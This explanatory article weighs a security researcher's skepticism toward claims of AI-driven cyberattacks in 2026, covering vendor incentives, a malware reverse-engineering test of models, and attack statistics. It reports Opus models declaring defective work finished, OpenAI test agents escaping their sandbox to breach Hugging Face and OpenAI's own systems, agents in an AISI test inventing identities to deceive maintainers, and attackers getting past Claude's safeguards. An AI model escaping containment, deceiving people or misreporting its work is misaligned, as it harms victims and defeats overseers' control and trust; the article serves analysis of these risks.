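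The post was also partly against Anthropic's interest. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A company that only wanted to promote its own products would have little reason to tell customers that a freely available model had nearly matched one it had withheld from the public five months earlier.

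The comparison of safeguards is the weaker part of Anthropic's case. The company tested its own product against a competitor's, and the GTG-1002 attackers had already got past Claude's safeguards. The bypass rate also matters less than it seems for an open-weight model because, as AISI points out, people can remove the safeguards altogether and run copies where nobody can monitor them. A capable attacker could have done this even if Z.ai's safeguards were as good as Claude's, whereas Anthropic can at least ban an account when it notices an attack. The strongest objection to GLM-5.3 is therefore that Z.ai published the weights. That objection would also help Anthropic the most if it became law.

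Blanco also reports a counterargument from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. By October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model, and Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. That is a fair reply to anyone who predicted immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran on private hardware. Anthropic's claim was also about what attackers could now do, so the lack of publicly linked attacks doesn't refute it.

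The show made a better argument in its October 2 notes when it asked why the labs' cyber programs do so little for defenders. Later that month, Three Buddy Problem contrasted guardrails that stop defenders with GLM-5.3, which "happily does the work". Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had already turned to an earlier GLM model to investigate a breach after American models refused to help. Anthropic's post mentioned the benefit to defenders but gave it much less attention than the danger, so it is reasonable to criticize the post's emphasis. But "fear-mongering" goes further than the evidence, because independent assessments support what Anthropic said about the model's abilities.

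### SentinelOne and the podcast's sponsors

The argument from incentives also applies to Guerrero-Saade's employer, SentinelOne. On October 21, 2026, its chief executive, Tomer Weingarten, told the company's annual conference that every assumption behind security had been "totally shattered" in the past twelve months. SentinelOne launched a product for detecting and stopping harmful AI agents the same day, as Alspach (2026) reports in *SentinelOne CEO's 5 Boldest AI Statements At OneCon 2026*. Weingarten also promoted the kind of platform SentinelOne sells when the company reported its quarterly results on December 3. He said that defending against AI attacks required a platform that could act on its own "at machine speed", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SentinelOne CEO Bets on Autonomous AI Defense to Win Enterprise Budgets* (2026).

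Weingarten also said in the keynote that almost every attack SentinelOne sees is "augmented with AI". The company protects many customers and may have good data on this, but he didn't define "augmented". The word could cover a deceptive email that a chatbot polished as well as a break-in that an AI agent carried out alone. Anthropic's 80 to 90 percent figure also depends on an undefined term. By the standard Guerrero-Saade applied to unpatched.ai, his own chief executive had not demonstrated the claim.

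The notes for the show's next three regular episodes, on October 24, October 30 and November 8, list no segment about the keynote. This is weak evidence of favoritism, because the hosts skip most executives' speeches, the notes don't include everything the hosts say, and few employees would criticize their chief executive on a podcast. Still, Guerrero-Saade now advises SentinelOne's leadership, so listeners can't expect him to examine its marketing as freely as Anthropic's.

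Guerrero-Saade's employer, SentinelOne, profits when customers fear AI attacks, so he undercuts its sales pitch when he says the evidence is thin. That is some reason to think he is sincere, but it doesn't make him more likely to be right.

SentinelOne also has a commercial tie to OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival. Insider Monkey's *SentinelOne (S) Expands Wayfinder With OpenAI's Newest Cyber Model* describes services that the company began building on OpenAI's technology in September 2026. This tie could in theory make Guerrero-Saade harder on Anthropic, but the record of Three Buddy Problem doesn't suggest it, since the show covered a report on rogue OpenAI agents that same month.

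The podcast has its own commercial interests. Its sponsors in late 2025 and 2026 included Thinkst Canary, which sells decoys that alert a company to intruders, and Material Security and ThreatLocker, which sell protection for email accounts and computers. The March segment on AI hype featured the views of Meer, who founded Thinkst, although a different company sponsored that episode. The show also competes for listeners, and a title about Anthropic being "afraid" probably attracts more listeners than a title about safeguard tests.

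The podcast's most frequent sponsor in 2026 was TLPBLACK, which sells threat intelligence, including feeds of indicators and daily malware samples. The hosts often complain that companies don't publish such material. Free indicators would give TLPBLACK more to work with but could also make its paid feed less valuable, so it is hard to say whether the company would benefit if more were published. Guerrero-Saade's complaints about weak evidence are older than any sponsorship, since his Virus Bulletin paper came out two years before the podcast's first episode aired in December 2017.

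## Has AI changed what attackers can do, and does his skepticism hold up?

Guerrero-Saade doubts many reports about AI attacks, but he accepts that AI is useful. The best evidence of this is a test he and a colleague published in July 2026, in which one model did work that earlier models had failed at. The evidence about attackers is more mixed. By December 2026, the best models could break into well-defended test networks, and a few real attacks had relied heavily on AI. But security companies that counted ordinary attacks had found little sign of AI in them.

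### What he thinks AI can do

The test was about reverse engineering, in which an analyst works out what a program does without its source code. On June 5, 2026, Three Buddy Problem discussed "AI eating reverse engineering" and what would follow if anyone could reverse engineer any program for $5. Guerrero-Saade took a more careful view than the show's in *Sol Searching*, which he wrote with Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro and SentinelLABS published on July 22. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* is a lightly edited copy of *Sol Searching*.

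They wrote that SentinelLABS had been optimistic about language models since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Early models helped with teaching, but language models were too crude for real cases until OpenAI introduced its first "reasoning" model in September 2024. SentinelOne now has AI agents analyze malware as a team. Red Sky Alliance's *Automated LLM Malware Analysis* describes a system in which one Claude model directs several others, each with a different reverse-engineering tool.

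For their test, Guerrero-Saade and Bernadett-Shapiro used fast16, malware from 2005 that sabotages software for modeling nuclear weapons. Its main file looks like an ordinary Windows service but contains encrypted scripts and a driver that analysts easily mistake for a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence. The driver actually uses 101 rules to find particular byte sequences in other programs and change the code there. To learn the malware's purpose, an analyst has to work out which programs the rules target and how the changes would affect their calculations.

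Vitaly Kamluk, who presented the discovery at the Black Hat Asia conference, reported that five leading models had failed to make sense of the file on their own. At best they got as far as calling it a rootkit, which is also where most human analysts began. With two of the models as assistants, a less experienced analyst could do in eight to ten hours what had taken Kamluk three weeks. A claim of uplift needs this kind of comparison, although this one involves a defender rather than an attacker. It may overstate how much the models helped, since work goes faster once someone knows the answer.

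### The fast16 test

Each model received the malware, a workspace with no internet access, and IDA Pro, a standard reverse-engineering program. In the first of eight stages, the model had to label all of the malware by naming variables, sorting functions and recovering the hidden parts. It could write up its findings only after that, and it had to tie each one to a specific address or file. The researchers judged the labeled malware rather than a written report because a model can make a report plausible by guessing.

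The later stages tested how the model handled new evidence. The model received copies of LS-DYNA, the engineering software that fast16 targets, and then of PKPM and MOHID, two programs that were the wrong targets. It had to check a claim by the security company Symantec about another possible target, compare other researchers' conclusions with its own, and write a publishable report. In the last stage, it had to reconsider when new files arrived.

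OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sometimes ran for a day or two without stopping but never got past the first stage. GLM-5.2 had a single run on a $100 budget and lost 113 functions, which it had to restore. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 got further, but they kept reporting work as ready while it still had visible defects. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest model at the time, finished all eight stages in each of its three runs.

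In one run, Sol found that some of the 101 rules also matched code in PKPM and MOHID, and proposed that fast16 might be a harmless compatibility tool. It then checked what changes the matches would produce, and found a meaningful series in LS-DYNA but only scattered fragments in the other two programs. Sol withdrew the idea, kept the measurements, and marked the theory as rejected so that later work wouldn't rely on it. Guerrero-Saade and Bernadett-Shapiro had made similar observations early in their own investigation, and they thought Sol found better grounds for the correction than they had.

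Sol made serious errors, and human operators stepped in at important moments. The researchers did not conclude that it could replace a senior analyst. They recommended using such models as supervised investigators and expected that one expert directing them could produce far more than before.

The test covers one piece of malware and only a few runs of each model. SentinelLABS had already published its fast16 research, so a model trained afterward might have seen some of the answers, though it would still have had to find the supporting code. SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026), a webinar announcement, says that Bernadett-Shapiro led the test and that two of six model families finished it. Since the podcast's notes call Sol the only public model to finish, the second was presumably unavailable to the public. The announcement also describes an automated check that reported "no failures" for a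 wrong conclusion.

The study meets the standard Guerrero-Saade applied to unpatched.ai in March 2025, and the researchers also shared their best files so others could check them against the malware.

His next result doesn't meet that standard. The notes for August 8 list "JAGS's unpublished Opus 5 benchmark", which was "grinding to 25% and stuck". Opus 5 had come out about two weeks earlier. It is unclear from the notes what the percentage measures, how many runs he made or whether he used fast16 again. This early impression from an experienced tester is weak evidence about the model.

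Stronger models have appeared since that summer. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described tests on a simulated network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two newer OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. Sol, which had done well on fast16, failed every time. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer might not get the same results, but the models' abilities improved greatly in five months.

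### How often attackers use it

Counts from security companies support Guerrero-Saade's caution about what attackers are doing. Sophos, a British security company, reviewed 86 cases tagged as involving AI from the year ending June 29, 2026, and found that only 34 were tagged correctly. In nearly all of those 34, attackers had made fake versions of products such as Claude and ChatGPT to trick people into installing malware, which doesn't require using AI. Unit 42 saw only 12 of 405 AI malware samples, or about 3 percent, in production.

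The threat intelligence company Recorded Future reached a similar judgment in *AI Malware*, concluding that AI was making existing methods more productive without adding fundamentally new tactics, techniques or procedures. It found that many announcements of the "first-ever" AI malware were narrow research demonstrations, and it found no confirmed case of malware that ran its own AI model on a victim's machine. That may change. In an October interview with Naraine and Guerrero-Saade on *Three Buddy Problem*, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that small, capable models could revive self-spreading worms around 2030.

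These counts probably miss many attacks that used AI, because a victim who finds a script or a deceptive email may not be able to tell that a model wrote it. Sophos's review also ended before GPT-6 Astra came out. The low numbers suggest that until mid-2026 defenders seldom met an attack in which AI made an obvious difference, but they can't establish that attackers rarely use AI.

The podcast took up the question on July 4, in a segment titled "Can AI actually run an attack? (Spoiler: 14 detections)". The title suggests that an AI-run attack set off fourteen alarms, which would make such an attack possible but noisy. The notes don't identify the attack or the product that detected it, so the objection to Anthropic's undefined 80 to 90 percent applies to this number too.

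Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, disputed a different claim in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). Vendors were telling customers that AI had brought attackers up to "machine speed" and that only AI could stop them. He pointed out that WannaCry had infected millions of systems on its own nine years earlier, and that the defenses against such attacks don't require AI. He is right that automated attacks were fast before AI, but an AI agent can try something else when a step fails, whereas a worm repeats the steps its author gave it.

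### Attacks that relied on AI

In *AI Security 2026* (2026), Sophos also reported one of the best examples of a criminal using agents. In May 2026, it found an attacker running about a dozen of them inside a customer's network. The agents wrote malware and tested it against security products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft, saving each result and improving on it in the next round. They produced nearly 80 modules and more than 70 ways of avoiding detection. The attacker later used the output to steal data and deploy ransomware.

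Sophos acknowledged that the methods weren't new, which agrees with Recorded Future's judgment. But the attacker got the output of a small software team from a commercial coding assistant, and there was a real victim. This is stronger evidence than Anthropic had published about GTG-1002, because Sophos could see what happened on the customer's network. It is still one case, from a company that serves more than 625,000 organizations.

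VoidLink shows how little time and labor malware development can now take. AI largely built this malware framework, a set of parts that an attacker can combine for different jobs, in under a week. IBM's *The newest AI malware vs. 40 years of hacker culture* introduced it as possibly the first thoroughly documented framework made with significant AI help, then discussed whether that mattered much. For a defender, AI-written malware may behave just like human-written malware. AI's help matters more for the number of attackers, because a project that once needed a team may now need one competent developer. We can't infer from the speed of development how many victims VoidLink had.

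Also in May 2026, Google reported that AI had found a zero-day, a software flaw still unknown to the program's maker. Another security podcast, Black Hills Information Security's *AI Security Ops*, covered it in a segment on skepticism, validation and the "Trust Me Bro" problem. Guerrero-Saade had raised the same problem over unpatched.ai. A flaw can be real and serious even when the only evidence of how it was found is the company's word.

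Reports of states using AI agents have also become more common. The consultancy Booz Allen wrote in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August. In October, SentinelOne's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly in Cybersecurity* (2026) described actors linked to China using AI agents in an attack on a cloud supply chain.

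Booz Allen used its examples to argue for faster investment in AI offense and defense, a field where it does business. It also repeated Anthropic's claim that the GTG-1002 campaign was "conducted almost entirely by AI", without mentioning the doubts about it.

### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is harder for a skeptic to dismiss. The company announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production network. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), agents uploaded a malicious dataset, exploited flaws in the software that processed it, and reached internal databases and credentials.

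Two days later, the podcast covered this with less care than it asks of AI labs. An episode title called it "the First Fully Autonomous AI Attack", without a question mark, and the notes claimed that the agent had "generated 17,000 alerts before anyone caught it". Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded actions, not alerts, after the attack.

OpenAI admitted on July 21 that the agents were its own, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. Models it was testing had escaped from their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. The podcast's next episode included a segment headed "Marketing stunt or real incident?" and a complaint that the admission had been "spun into a partnership announcement". The show notes don't attribute the suspicion to Guerrero-Saade or include the hosts' answer.

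The evidence strongly suggests that the breach wasn't a stunt. Hugging Face disclosed it before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. Sources told Reuters that OpenAI didn't know of the connection until it read Hugging Face's post, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI later disclosed the still more embarrassing fact that, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, its agents had worked together to exploit a flaw in the company's own testing infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

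The complaint about presentation is fairer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI gave the details in a talk at the Black Hat conference in August instead of publishing the written account that companies usually provide. Underhill (2026) reported in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* that a technical report followed later that month.

Another complaint on the podcast in July was that there was "no independent referee". In August the evaluator METR provided some independent scrutiny. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

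The breach shows that AI agents can carry out a real intrusion from start to finish, but it is weaker evidence of what criminals can do. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and an internal model that outsiders couldn't use did most of the hacking. Few attackers could run that many agents at once. OpenAI's advantages over criminals may not last, since GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already public.

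SentinelLABS analyzed the breach in an August 13 article, which Guerrero-Saade's author page doesn't list and Red Sky Alliance carries a copy of as *Four Disclosures, One Pattern*. Most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed, and no single step was a breakthrough. They succeeded over about two and a half days because they kept rebuilding their tools and returning to abandoned leads until they could combine several ordinary weaknesses to get in. SentinelLABS had seen this behavior in the fast16 test, where Sol stood out by recovering from its mistakes.

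The article also covers three other incidents and treats them separately. Models from Anthropic and Meta reached outside companies because a contractor had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. In an AISI test that deliberately allowed internet access, agents invented identities to deceive the maintainers of an open-source project. Of the four incidents, only OpenAI's involved agents defeating a working barrier. SentinelLABS called the sample small and biased because all the organizations kept detailed logs and were already monitoring their models.

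This analysis complicates the show's frequent demand for indicators of compromise (IOCs). The agents wrote new code whenever they needed it, so file hashes would help other defenders very little, as with the Russian group GTG-20006. The agents also sent their commands through public file-sharing and text-sharing sites, and blocking those sites would disrupt legitimate users. SentinelLABS recommended tracking the sequence of an agent's actions and the accounts it used. A good report on an AI-run attack may therefore need fewer IOCs and a much more detailed timeline.

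### Whether he changed his mind

Guerrero-Saade changed his view of AI's ability to do reverse engineering because of a result he could examine, and he published the evidence. He and Bernadett-Shapiro wrote that when SentinelLABS began its work on fast16, an AI model could assist with the investigation but couldn't conduct it alone. By July, they thought Sol had extended what was possible.

His view of attackers is harder to trace because the podcast's notes rarely distinguish between the hosts' views. The hosts seem to have accepted the Hugging Face breach as real but remained suspicious of the people explaining it. On August 8 they struggled to decide "whether to clap or panic" at OpenAI's talk. By September 4, according to Security Conversations' *Three Secret AI Civilizations Rose and Fell. Nobody Checked the Logs* (2026), they were questioning the security expertise of the nonprofit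 groups drawing lessons from the breach.

The notes attribute one proposal to Guerrero-Saade. On July 31 he proposed scrapping the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and permanently disabling vulnerable devices. The notes don't connect this to AI, but someone who thought the danger was mostly hype would be unlikely to suggest such a drastic remedy.

In the November 8 episode, the hosts discussed OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which had produced 948 exploits for the Linux operating system for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. A month earlier, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM had described on the show how she used older Claude models to build working attacks on Windows for about $180 apiece, with results close to those of Mythos. Palmiotti is an expert, and a beginner might get far less from the same models.

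Yet attacks had not risen to match. Aaron Grattafiori of the security company Umbriel AI discussed with Naraine and Guerrero-Saade why a "vuln apocalypse" had not become an "exploit apocalypse". Another October guest, the former US intelligence official Joel Todoroff, discussed with them paying a system administrator instead of "burning tokens" on AI. A cheaper exploit doesn't help an attacker much if they can bribe an employee or steal a password.

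The $6.34 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which the hosts called the largest crypto hack ever, began with an engineer's compromised laptop. On October 30, the hosts asked whether AI had helped, but they didn't answer the question in the notes.
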